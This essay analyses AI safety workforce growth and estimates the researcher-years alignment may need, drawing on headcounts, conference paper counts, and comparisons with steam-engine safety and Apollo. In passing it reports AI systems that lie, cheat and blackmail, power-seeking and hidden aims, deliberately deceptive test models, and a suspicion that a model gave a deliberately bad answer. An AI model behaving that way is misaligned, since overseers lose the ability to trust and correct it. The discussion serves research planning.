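*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, expanded the list to 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active, with 604 full-time equivalents. The largest were the UK's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), and Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each). About 40% of the 604 worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The category is broader than alignment because it includes AI security firms, but they account for only 21 people.

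The 2025 list includes only two people who work alone, and it has no counterpart to the 80 "others" counted in 2022. It also leaves out people who spend part of their time on safety at an organisation that mostly does other things, as many university researchers do.

### How many people are missing?

Several commenters thought the 2025 count was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another was surprised that the table listed so few people at DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and that he could have underestimated the numbers at fast-growing companies. He also conceded that these companies might have many more people who sometimes work on safety.

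OpenAI has 15 people in the table, about 0.5% of its staff of roughly 3,000. In Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, safety teams make up less than 5% of all staff at the highest-scoring of five big AI companies and less than 1% at the lowest. These are upper limits, so they don't contradict McAleese, but 2% of OpenAI's staff would be 60 people.

The review also has a category for iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly training it on judgements of its output. Most AI companies have teams that do this, and Arb Research estimates that they total more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". Including them would nearly double the size of the field. Whether they should be included depends on how alignment research is defined, because much of this work simply makes a chatbot more useful to customers.

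One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* tried to estimate the undercount. In 2022, McAleese thought the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. By 2025, he had raised his figure for 2016 to more than 100. If he keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the current count is probably missing similar people. Based on the size of past revisions, the commenter thought the true headcount was 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or between 900 and 1,200.

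McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but he had also changed how he estimated past staff. Applying the 2022 method to the 2025 table separates the two effects. It gives about 33 researchers for 2016, compared with 108 under the new method. The change in method therefore accounts for nearly all of the revision for that year, which removes most of the support for the commenter's argument.

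An undercount of that size is still plausible for other reasons. The missing independent researchers and a larger DeepMind team would add perhaps 90 people, and universities could add many more. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese himself suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number "could be much higher".

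### Past staff and the fitted growth rate

McAleese built his growth curve by estimating each organisation's staff in 2025 and assuming that it had employed that many people since its founding. His curve therefore includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, its first year, when they make up 60% of the whole field. In 2022, he had instead assumed that each organisation's staff had grown linearly since its founding.

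The table applies both assumptions to his 2025 list and compares the results with other people's estimates and his own from 2022.

| Year | Constant staff | Gradual staffing | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | at most 30 |
| 2017 | 110 | 42 | about 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 81 | about 50 |
| 2022 | 386 | 186 | 197 at named organisations, 277 in all |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | – |

The 2015 estimate is the recollection of a commenter who was around at the time, and McAleese accepted that his own figure was too high. The 2017 and 2020 estimates come from a Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd and a Vox article, both cited in McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. People defined the field differently, so none of the comparisons is exact, but gradual staffing is closer in every row.

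If the early headcounts are too high, the fitted growth rate is too low, because the field reaches 604 with less growth. Fitting a steady growth rate to the totals from 2010 to 2025 gives 21% a year for the constant-staff totals, the same as McAleese's figure, and 31% for the gradual totals. As McAleese notes, gradual staffing is wrong for an organisation that hires quickly and then stays the same size, so 31% is probably somewhat too high.

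Under either assumption, growth was much faster after 2020. With constant staff it was 12% a year from 2010 to 2020 and 31% from 2020 to 2025. With gradual staffing it was 24% and 50% over the same periods. The slowdown in the constant-staff total at the end, from 580 in 2024 to 604 in 2025, is mostly an artefact. The method doesn't count hiring by existing organisations, and the 2025 figure, which dates from September, leaves out any organisations founded in the last three months of the year.

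### Growth between the two counts

Between the 2022 and 2025 counts, the workforce grew from 300 to 600 people, or 26% a year. This comparison requires no assumption about how organisations grew. The rate is close to the 28% that McAleese found in 2022 by fitting a curve to estimates going back to 2000, which assumed that organisations added staff gradually.

His 2022 model nevertheless predicted only 484 researchers for 2025, about 20% fewer than he counted that year. The prediction fell short mainly because the model's curve started too low. At 28% a year, a curve that reaches 484 in 2025 passes through about 230 in 2022, but he had counted 277 that year. Starting from 277, the same rate would have given 581 for 2025.

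However, part of the growth between the counts comes from a better search. About 140 of the 604 people in the 2025 table work for groups founded by 2022 that the earlier list doesn't name, including a centre at Stanford with 20 people and several university laboratories. Without these groups, the growth from 277 people is 18.5% a year. That is probably too low, since some of their members were among the 80 "others" in 2022 and some joined later.

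Most of this evidence is consistent with average long-run growth of 20% to 30% a year. The baseline case's 21% is near the bottom of that range, and it is even lower relative to growth since 2020.

Other published growth rates add little independent evidence. *Methodology*, the page that explains how Arb Research compiled its review, says the field is "growing at around 20% a year" but gives no calculation. The review listed about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, an increase its compilers attribute both to growth and to having "looked harder". *AI safety undervalues founders* says the number of researchers working in the field is growing at 25% a year, much more slowly than applications to training programmes. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, one of these programmes, also uses 25%, and in a remark quoted in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* he traces the figure to McAleese.

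### Three estimates of effort to date

In the baseline, the field has always grown by 21% a year, which gives 3,148 researcher-years of effort to date. If the rate had always been 31%, the total would be about 2,200, because the field would have reached 600 people in less time and done less work along the way.

A more direct method is to multiply each organisation's staff, as listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by the number of years since its founding, stopping in 2024 for the three that closed that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 10 people from 2000 to 2024, contributes 240 researcher-years. The total for all the organisations is 2,857. DeepMind accounts for 450 of those researcher-years, which is surely too many, because the calculation counts 30 safety researchers there for every year since its founding.

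Accounting for gradual staffing corrects this and lowers the total to 1,429 researcher-years. An organisation that grows linearly from nothing to its present size has had, on average, half its present staff, so it has done half as much work as it would have at that size throughout.

| Method | Effort to date (researcher-years) | Share since September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount ÷ growth rate (baseline) | 3,148 | 61% |
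| Sum over organisations, constant staff | 2,857 | 67% |
| Sum over organisations, gradual staffing | 1,429 | 78% |

The first two results are close, but they don't confirm each other, because the 21% comes from the same constant-staff histories that the second method adds up. Both therefore count the same excess of early researchers. The estimates in the earlier table support a figure nearer to 1,429, at least for the people McAleese counts.

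If McAleese missed the same share of people in every year, including them would raise total effort and the present headcount by the same factor, so the ratio between the two would not change. With gradual staffing, the field's work to date would still equal about 2.4 years of work by its present members, compared with 5.2 years in the baseline case.

Uncertainty about the amount of past research has a fairly small effect on the completion date. Suppose that alignment needs 10,000 researcher-years, including past work. If the field has done 3,148, the baseline workforce needs another 6.1 years. If it has done only 1,429, the workforce needs 6.9 years, about ten months longer.

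### Why is Dearnaley's estimate so much higher?

In March 2026, Roger Dearnaley estimated that 3,600 to 27,000 person-years had gone into alignment research, with a midpoint (geometric mean) of about 10,000. The low end of his range is higher than all three estimates in the table.

Some of the difference arises because *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses wider criteria, counting academics, independent researchers and people who spend only part of their time on safety. It also adds 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how language models learn, to the extent that safety work depends on that research.

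Dearnaley got these numbers by asking versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT for rough estimates, most of them based on McAleese's data and some on further searches. Claude's answers ranged from 3,800 to 12,600. ChatGPT first gave 3,500 to 7,900, but when it searched for other sources it gave 9,000 to 23,000 and then 12,000 to 26,000. The answers differed mostly because the models scaled up McAleese's figures by different amounts to account for omissions and the wider criteria. Dearnaley couldn't find a clear reason for this, and in a footnote he considers whether one of the models was deliberately giving a bad answer. His final range runs from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum, so it shows how far the models' answers differed rather than a measured margin of error.

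One of Dearnaley's figures should be directly comparable with McAleese's table. Using what Dearnaley describes as McAleese's stricter criteria, Claude estimated 5,000 to 7,500 person-years. The table's total is too low to match that. Even on the most generous assumption about their past, its 604 active researchers would have done 2,857 researcher-years, and another half-year up to March 2026 would add only about 300.

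Dearnaley doesn't show the model's working, but counting non-technical staff could explain the gap. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also has a table of organisations in policy, governance and advocacy. Multiplying each organisation's staff by the years since its founding gives another 2,375 researcher-years. The two tables together come to about 5,200 in September 2025 and 5,800 in March 2026, well inside the model's range. If this is what happened, the figure covers more than alignment research, because it includes campaigners and government officials. The model may also have overestimated the number of researchers in the early years.

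If the field has always grown by 21% a year, Dearnaley's midpoint of 10,000 researcher-years to date corresponds to about 1,900 researchers today. Anyone who uses that midpoint therefore has to replace McAleese's headcount of 600, which describes a smaller group.

### What can publications add?

Dearnaley still considered McAleese's count the best single source he had found. Counting papers gives an independent measure of growth because it doesn't require guessing how many people an organisation employed ten years ago.

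*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted at three big machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety. There were 26 such papers in 2020, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 so far in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come. From 2020 to 2025, the number nearly doubled each year on average, while the total number of accepted papers grew by 27% a year.

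The research workforce is unlikely to have doubled every year as well. The count includes only conference papers, but much of the older field published its work in blog posts, company reports and preprints that never reached a conference. If researchers began sending more of their work to conferences, the number of papers would rise faster than the number of people. The topics also differ from those of McAleese's organisations. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, but another 298 are on making models robust to manipulated inputs. Nine are on AI control and 27 on agent foundations.

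The compilers then checked the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and for 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could obtain. They conclude that most of the growth now comes from outside the dedicated organisations, even though these publish more every year.

This is the best evidence that a list of organisations misses a large and growing part of the research. We can't use it to work out how many people are missing, because a doctoral student may write one paper on jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules) and then return to another subject, and the compilers estimate that they overlooked about 10% of the links to organisations. But since more than four fifths of the 2026 papers came from outside the listed organisations, an undercount of 50% to 100% no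 longer seems unreasonably large.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks the research literature, uses a much broader definition of safety that deliberately includes security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, selected by a machine-learning classifier. Output rose 312% over the period, or 33% a year. McAleese's researchers can have written only a small part of these articles, since to write them all, each would have needed to publish over a dozen a year.

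Growth in this wider literature also differs greatly between countries. From 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *AI safety*, the number of articles with American authors rose by 66%, or 11% a year, and the number with Chinese authors rose by 365%, or 36% a year. Chinese authors contributed to 12% of all the articles. McAleese's technical table includes only one group at a Chinese university, Peking University, and its 10 people are less than 2% of the total. Much of the Chinese work may have little to do with alignment as he defines it, but if that changed, a count made mostly from organisations known to English-speaking researchers would be slow to reflect it.

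### Growth in AI capabilities staff

Alignment researchers are trying to keep up with a much larger group of people who make AI more capable. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggested that this group was growing faster, by perhaps 30% to 40% a year. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers was doubling roughly every two years, or growing about 41% a year.

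These figures don't measure the same thing as McAleese's. OpenAI's tenfold growth works out at 78% a year, but its employees include salespeople and lawyers. The commenter also compared the AI industry's growth over the last few years with the safety workforce's average growth since 2010. Since 2020 the safety workforce has grown by 31% a year even on the constant-staff assumption, and by 50% with gradual staffing, so there may be no gap when both are measured over the same period.

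Publication data are also inconclusive. At the three conferences, the share of safety papers rose from 0.7% in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, so safety research grew much faster than machine learning as a whole. But ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on large language models rose by 886% between 2019 and 2024, or 58% a year, which is faster than safety articles grew in either the United States or China.

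The difference in size between the capabilities and safety workforces is much clearer than the difference in their growth rates. In the 2022 Twitter thread, Todd compared about 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on capabilities. McAleese thought the second number was far too high because he would count only people who advance the best systems, but he had almost no doubt that they outnumbered safety researchers. If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year and safety staff by the baseline 21%, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would double in a little over six years.

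## How many researcher-years might alignment need?

People usually estimate how much effort alignment needs either by comparing it with a project whose total effort is known, or by judging what fraction of the work the field has already done and scaling up the effort to date. These estimates range from under 10,000 researcher-years to over three million.

### Olah's difficulty scale

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a Twitter thread about how hard alignment might be. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that expands on the thread, describes his view as a spectrum of difficulty. His diagram marks five points along it: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the famous unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check.

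In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the scale to judge how hard alignment is. He thinks it is at the trivial or steam-engine end if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He doesn't think the evidence rules out Apollo, and he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

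Olah's labels have no numbers. In the comments on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay about the same diagram, one reader suggested that the axis could crudely stand for person-hours, which would give a target for research effort. Another took the steam-engine label to mean that today's techniques, or others about as difficult, would keep working all the way to superintelligence, which gives no such target.

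### Steam engines and Apollo in person-years

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley tried to assign person-years to the scale, using rough estimates he requested from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. For steam engines, he wanted to count only safety work by people who mainly worked on safety. He found safety too hard to separate from the rest of the engineering in rocketry, so the Apollo estimate covers all of the work, including earlier rocket research that contributed to the Moon landings.

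| Work | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Early steam inventors (safety part) | 1700–1820 | 100–300 |
| Thermodynamics | 1820–1880 | 500–1,200 |
| Safety engineering and codes | 1850–1900 | 2,000–8,000 |
| Boiler inspectors | 1855–1900 | 10,000–20,000 |
| Steam-engine safety, total | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Early rocket pioneers | 1903–1945 | 250–350 |
| German V-2 rocket | 1936–1945 | 3,000–5,250 |
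| Post-war American rocketry | 1945–1960 | 86,000–113,000 |
| NASA and Apollo | 1958–1972 | 3.2–3.6 million |
| Apollo and its forerunners, total | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |

The steam-engine figures are not quite consistent. The low estimates add up to 12,600, not 15,000. The model's note on boiler inspectors multiplies 500 to 1,500 people by 45 years, which gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, but the table lists 10,000 to 20,000. The table's range would make sense if there were far fewer inspectors in the early decades, but the note doesn't include that adjustment. With the note's range, the total would be 25,000 to 77,000.

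NASA's own records allow a better check on Apollo. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) gives the number of people working for NASA each year, including contractors. That number rose from 46,700 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965 and fell to 246,200 in 1968. The nine annual figures add up to 2.25 million person-years.

For the remaining years, NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a workforce of about 243,000 in 1969 and 126,000 in 1974, and Van Nimmen and colleagues give about 150,000 in 1971. Linear interpolation for the missing years adds about 730,000 person-years up to 1972, bringing the total for the whole agency to about 3.0 million. The total excludes 1958 and 1959, when NASA was still small.

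The model's estimate of 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years for the crewed programmes (Mercury, Gemini and Apollo) is therefore more than the work everyone at NASA did on all its projects. Crewed spaceflight received 67% of the agency's research and development money over its first ten years. If it had the same share of the people, it took about 2.0 million person-years. Apollo alone was never more than 60% of NASA's effort, so it took 1.8 million person-years or less.

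The model's high figure may come from a common confusion between Apollo's workforce and NASA's. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 376,700 as the number of contractor employees working on the Apollo programme in 1965, but in Van Nimmen and colleagues' data this is the number of contractor employees for all of NASA.

Adding the forerunners to the corrected figure gives about 2.1 million person-years, which is 40% below the middle of the model's range but still 70 to 140 times its total for steam-engine safety. The correction hardly matters because neighbouring points on the scale are so far apart.

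Most of these people were not researchers, which is a bigger problem for an effort target. In 1968 nearly half of NASA's own staff were scientists and engineers. If the same were true of contractors, crewed spaceflight would have taken about a million scientist- and engineer-years. The real number is probably lower, because contractors also did the manufacturing.

### Where would alignment be on the scale?

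Dearnaley compares alignment today with steam-engine safety and rocketry at the point when each had received the same amount of work. His midpoint estimate for alignment work to date is 10,000 person-years. By his estimate, steam-engine safety reached that total in the 1880s, when it was close to done. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when the German engineers who had moved to the United States had test-fired most of the captured V-2s and were starting to design a better version. He thinks alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry, so the total effort it needs should lie between theirs.

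The comparison with steam depends heavily on how much alignment work has been done so far. At the low end of Dearnaley's range, 3,600 person-years, the matching date for steam is about 1870. Engineers then had working safety valves, and physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, but 76% to 88% of the work remained. Dearnaley concedes that an optimist could describe alignment in similar terms. The baseline case gives a similar figure, about 3,460 researcher-years, for March 2026, when he published his estimate. Someone who accepts McAleese's narrower count therefore has less reason to think that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety. However, Dearnaley used the broader criteria to count alignment and steam safety in the same way.

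His argument that alignment is ahead of early rocketry is weaker. He points out that in 1954 hardly anyone was talking about sending people into space, whereas investors are now betting heavily that companies can build and control human-level AI. But investors can be wrong about control even if they are right that companies can build such AI, and their money is mostly evidence of progress in AI capabilities.

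Even if he is right on both counts, the answer is imprecise. The geometric midpoint between 21,000 person-years for steam safety and 2.1 million for Apollo is about 210,000. Most people would find it hard to say whether alignment is more like a project of 50,000 person-years or one of 500,000, and the comparison gives them little help.

### What belongs to the project?

Boiler inspectors account for 68% to 79% of the steam-engine total. Without them, the estimate falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, and the baseline effort to date, 3,148 person-years, is already within that range. Whether to include them depends on what alignment work will involve. Inspecting boilers isn't research, but companies may need many people to test each new AI model in much the same way. If the target includes that work, the people who do it should also be counted in the workforce.

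The Human Genome Project raises the same difficulty. yourgenome's *Who was involved in the Human Genome Project?* puts its cost at $3 billion over 13 years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, including equipment, that would pay for 30,000 person-years, about the same as the high estimate for steam safety. But according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sequencing the human genome took only a small fraction of the budget. The project also covered other work in genetics and spent 3% to 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social issues. Sequencing the human genome would therefore account for far fewer person-years than the whole project.

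Finished projects look smaller in hindsight than they were, because historians count only the research that turned out to help. They include research on heat from the 1820s because it made boilers safer, although nobody doing it could be sure that it would. Dearnaley's Apollo estimate likewise counts foreign research only to the extent that it contributed to the American programme, so it leaves out the independent Soviet programme. The count of alignment research includes every dead end, because nobody yet knows which ones they are. If half of all alignment research turns out to be useless, a target based on counts of only useful past research needs to be doubled.

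Choosing projects that succeeded also introduces a bias. Apollo and steam-engine safety have totals because people finished them. P versus NP is the only unfinished project on Olah's scale, and nobody knows what its total will be.

The projects also stopped at different standards of safety. Apollo reached the Moon's surface on six of seven attempts, and three of its 33 astronauts died. Steam engines were reasonably safe by 1900, but boilers still exploded occasionally. Dearnaley expects alignment researchers to keep reducing the risk long after they know what to do, because a failure could kill everyone. That extra work could make alignment a much larger project than its technical difficulty alone would.

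### Judging the fraction already done

The other way to set a target is to divide the effort to date by the fraction of the work already done. The table does this for Dearnaley's guesses of 10%, or 20% excluding routine work, and for 40%, a level he is confident the field has not reached.

| Effort to date (researcher-years) | Target if 10% done | Target if 20% done, routine work left out | Minimum target (40% done) |
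|---|---|---|---|
| 1,429 (gradual staffing) | 14,300 | 7,100 | 3,600 |
| 3,148 (baseline) | 31,500 | 15,700 | 7,900 |
| 10,000 (Dearnaley's midpoint) | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

By Dearnaley's standards, the earlier example with 10,000 researcher-years remaining is optimistic, because it makes the field 24% done.

Dearnaley bases the estimate on a survey of what has changed since Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, listed his reasons for expecting disaster in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Some of those problems look smaller now that AI systems learn from human writing. One was that human values are too complicated to write down. Dearnaley thinks even a passable description would take about a gigabyte, too much to program by hand, but language models have learned much of this from their training text. Another was that an AI might think in concepts so foreign that people couldn't even explain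 to it what a diamond is, but language models use human concepts from the start.

Dearnaley acknowledges that understanding human values doesn't make an AI act on them, but he sees progress on that problem too. Researchers now deliberately train deceptive models to test whether their methods can detect the deception, and they have theories of how language models represent ideas and take on characters. He still puts the fraction as low as 10% because the field is young, many of its methods have only just begun to work, and he expects a great deal of painstaking work near the end.

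Hubinger's essay gives a good reason to distrust any such figure. In late 2025 he thought that researchers had so far met mainly the easy versions of the problems. People could still check a model's work by reading it, and the misaligned models they had found were easy to recognise, often because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He worried most about training AI systems to pursue long-term goals in the real world, for example by running a business, because this could reward them for seeking power and hiding their aims. Developers had done little of that training. If he is right, progress so far is a poor guide to how much work remains.

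A small fraction is also hard to judge by intuition. Raising it from 5% to 10% doubles the target, from 31,500 to 63,000 researcher-years in the baseline case.

### The long final stretch

Dearnaley cites an old joke to explain why the last part of a project takes so long: the first 80% of a job takes 80% of the time, and the remaining 20% takes another 80%. Taken literally, this means multiplying the original estimate by 1.6, but steam-engine safety suggests a larger correction.

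His own two figures imply that about half of alignment work is routine. If nearly all research so far has been non-routine, and it makes up 10% of all alignment work but 20% of the non-routine work, then non-routine work is half of the total. In the steam-engine table, inspectors alone make up more than two thirds of the total.

If the 20% is right but alignment has as large a routine share as steam safety, the baseline case's 15,700 researcher-years of non-routine work would be only 21% to 32% of the total. The target would rise to between 49,000 and 76,000 researcher-years, and the field would be 4% to 6% done instead of 10%.

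Apollo fits the pattern less well. NASA's workforce peaked in 1965 and had shrunk by 40% by 1968, the year before the first Moon landing, because designing and building the rockets and spacecraft took more people than flying them. It is unclear which pattern alignment would follow. If a method that works on one AI model also works on the next, most of the effort could come before the end, as with Apollo. If every new model needs a fresh round of tests and repairs, alignment will be more like boiler inspection, which has no natural end.

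### What if the field is missing an insight?

Dearnaley got an estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 person-years for P versus NP over the 55 years since Stephen Cook framed it. Using what he calls a very arbitrary guess at how much progress this represents, he puts the total at 6,000 to 60,000, similar to the range for steam-engine safety. Yet P versus NP is two places further along Olah's scale. The problem is hard because mathematicians lack an idea, and few people are able to look for it. They have shown that three general approaches cannot work, but nobody knows whether the next one will.

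Some researchers think that most current alignment work won't carry over to superintelligence, and that a solution depends on an abstract advance that only a few people are pursuing, or that nobody has thought of. If they are right, most of the effort so far has been exploration at best. If the right question needs 2,000 researcher-years of work, and one researcher-year in fifty goes to it, the field has to do 100,000 researcher-years in total.

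A simple insight can also take a long time to find. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is the function that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers later found that a much simpler rule, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, works far better. Nobody could have used the number of researcher-years already spent on neural networks to predict when this rule would be found.

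Suppose that every researcher-year has the same small chance of producing the missing idea, and that on average it takes m researcher-years. The chance of having found it after x researcher-years is

1 − e^(−x/m)

If m is 10,000, there is a 10% chance of success within the first 1,050 researcher-years, a 50% chance within 6,900, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23,000. Even someone who knew the average exactly could not predict the date with any confidence. Past effort also doesn't shorten the expected wait, which is still another 10,000 researcher-years if the idea hasn't turned up after 3,148. It is therefore meaningless to describe such a search as "10% done".

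Dearnaley doubts that alignment depends on one discovery. He argues that most safety work consists of adding precautions and fixing weak points until the result is safe enough. He expects alignment to resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography, where a single hard result can matter a great deal.

Dearnaley also questions the idea that controlling a superintelligence needs methods too clever for it to understand. He understands how evolution uses hormones such as oxytocin to make him care about his family, and he is happy to go along with it. This is a reasonable point about motivation, but the example also supports the other side, because he says he is only weakly aligned with what evolution selected for, leaving as many descendants as possible. A superintelligence that cared about a rough substitute for what its designers wanted could be very dangerous.

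His own examples suggest that alignment may need both precautions and insight. He accepts that nobody could have made aircraft safe without aerodynamics, or done a good job on steam engines without most of thermodynamics. Thermodynamics is about 4% of the effort in the steam-engine table, but hiring more boiler inspectors in 1850 would not have produced it sooner. If alignment needs a similar insight, an effort target covers only the work people know how to do, so it is a minimum for the total.

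### What if mistakes are fatal?

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a hundred years would probably be enough to solve alignment if humanity had unlimited retries. Yudkowsky had already made much the same argument in *AGI Ruin*.

*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* argues that humanity would very likely settle on a wrong theory, even with 300 years to develop one, if it could not build a superintelligence a few times and see what happened. It compares this to astronomy, where most scholars believed that the Sun went around the Earth until Galileo saw moons orbiting Jupiter through his telescope. More years of argument without a telescope might not have changed their minds.

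These periods are hard to turn into effort targets because the total depends on how fast the workforce grows. A constant workforce of 600 would do 60,000 researcher-years of work in a century, but one that started at 600 and grew 21% a year would end the century with more than 100 billion researchers. The comparison between 100 and 300 years is about the value of retries. On this view, 100 years with retries is worth more than 300 years without them.

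*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* applies the argument to the easy end of Olah's scale. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. It had no brakes, which earlier steam engines, such as pumps, had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. He could learn from the crash, but the essay argues that a similar oversight with a superintelligence could kill everyone, even if fixing it would have taken very little work. A low effort target therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Developers in a race might also skip the work, even if little was needed.

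One commenter replied that this stretches the comparison. If alignment were as easy as the steam engine, in Olah's sense, developers could learn from weaker models and the lessons would carry over. Dearnaley similarly argues for studying weaker models, because AI systems can lie, cheat and blackmail before they are clever enough to get away with it, so researchers can practise catching them while failure is still survivable. But he also sees "a vast and dangerous gap" between thinking that an approach may work on superintelligence and having tested it safely.

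Hubinger accepts part of MIRI's premise. He expects developers will eventually need a training method they can trust without being able to check the result, and that the best evidence for such a method will come from careful tests on deliberately misaligned models. These tests take researcher-years, and running more of them should improve the odds of success. But if MIRI is right, no number of tests on weaker systems can replace observing a superintelligence, and the field could reach its effort target and still have the wrong theory.

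## How far does the completion date move with the growth rate and the target?

Estimates of the effort target range from under 10,000 researcher-years to over three million, and most estimates of the field's long-run growth are between 20% and 30% a year. The formula T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gR/N₀) shows how much these disagreements change the completion date. Here T is the number of years until completion, g is the growth rate, R is the remaining effort in researcher-years, and N₀ is the current number of researchers. The table gives T for a field that starts with 600 researchers, for three amounts of remaining effort.

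| Annual growth | 10,000 researcher-years | 100,000 researcher-years | 1,000,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 29.7 | 53.2 |
| 21% | 7.5 | 18.3 | 30.2 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 14.5 | 23.2 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 10.4 | 16.1 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.2 |

A hundred times as much work takes a hundred times as long with no growth, but only four times as long at 21% annual growth. The first few percentage points of growth make the most difference. For a target of a million researcher-years, raising annual growth from zero to 10% cuts the time needed from 1,667 years to 53, while raising it from 50% to 100% shortens it by only six years.

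Reaching a large target quickly requires a very large workforce. Headcount on the completion date is N₀ + gR, so a field that completes a million researcher-years at 50% annual growth ends up with about 406,000 people, roughly as many as worked for NASA and its contractors in 1965.

### Making the target larger

When the remaining effort is large, the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters, and the formula becomes approximately

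T ≈ ln(gR/N₀) ÷ g

Doubling R then adds one doubling time to the wait, which is ln(2) ÷ g, or 3.6 years in the baseline case. Multiplying R by ten adds ln(10) ÷ g, or 12.1 years. The increases in the table are slightly smaller, at 10.8 years from 10,000 to 100,000 and 11.9 years from 100,000 to a million, because the 1 still has some effect.

"Large" here means well above N₀/g, which is 3,148 researcher-years in the baseline case. Below that, the field behaves more like a constant workforce. Going from 1,000 remaining researcher-years to 2,000 nearly doubles the wait, from 1.4 years to 2.6. If the field has always grown at the same rate, the rule is exact when applied to the whole effort target, including past work. The wait is then ln(E/C) ÷ g, so doubling the target adds exactly 3.6 years whatever its size.

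The baseline field finishes in 2040 if 50,000 researcher-years remain and in 2052 if 500,000 remain. A tenfold error in the target therefore moves the completion date by only twelve years, though that is still a long time in AI.

On the completion date, the field is doing N_T researcher-years of work a year, where N_T is its headcount on that date, so adding one researcher-year to the target delays completion by 1/N_T years. An extra researcher-year that somebody contributes today, on top of the field's normal growth, brings completion forward by the same amount. The shift is 3.5 hours if 10,000 researcher-years remain, 27 minutes if 100,000 remain, and less than three minutes if a million remain.

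Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses the same rule to value an extra dollar of research funding. He assumes that the dollar doesn't change what anyone else spends, though he points out that it might attract other funders or lead them to think the problem no longer needs their money.

### Raising the growth rate

Extra growth has more effect the longer it lasts. If two fields start at the same size and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 21% a year, the first will be 1.4 times as large as the second after five years and 4.2 times as large after 20.

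Differentiating the formula for T with respect to g gives the effect of a small change. The wait shortens by

(T − R/N_T) × (rise in g ÷ g)

R/N_T is the time the final workforce would take to supply all the remaining effort. It can't exceed 1/g, which is 5.2 years in the baseline case. When the target is near, R/N_T makes up much of the wait, so faster growth saves little time. For a distant target it is only a small part, so a rise in g shortens the wait almost proportionally.

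Raising growth from 21% to 22% a year brings the completion date forward by about two months for a target of 10,000 researcher-years, seven months for 100,000, and a year for a million. Raising it from 21% to 30%, near the top of the long-run estimates, brings the date forward by 1.1, 3.8 and 7 years for the same three targets. Making the target ten times larger delays the date by 11 or 12 years. Disagreement about the target therefore matters more than disagreement about past growth, although growth is much easier to measure.

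### Hiring once or growing faster?

Suppose a funder could either double the field at once, to 1,200 people who then increase by 21% a year as before, or leave it at 600 and raise its growth rate to 50%. (Whether alignment could keep up 50% growth is a separate question.)

| Remaining effort (researcher-years) | Years saved by doubling headcount now | Years saved by 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
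| 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 14.2 |

For a target of 10,000 researcher-years, the two options finish at about the same time. The faster-growing field has more people after 3.2 years, but it takes another two years to catch up in total work. By then each field has done about 10,600 researcher-years, so the faster-growing field reaches any larger target sooner.

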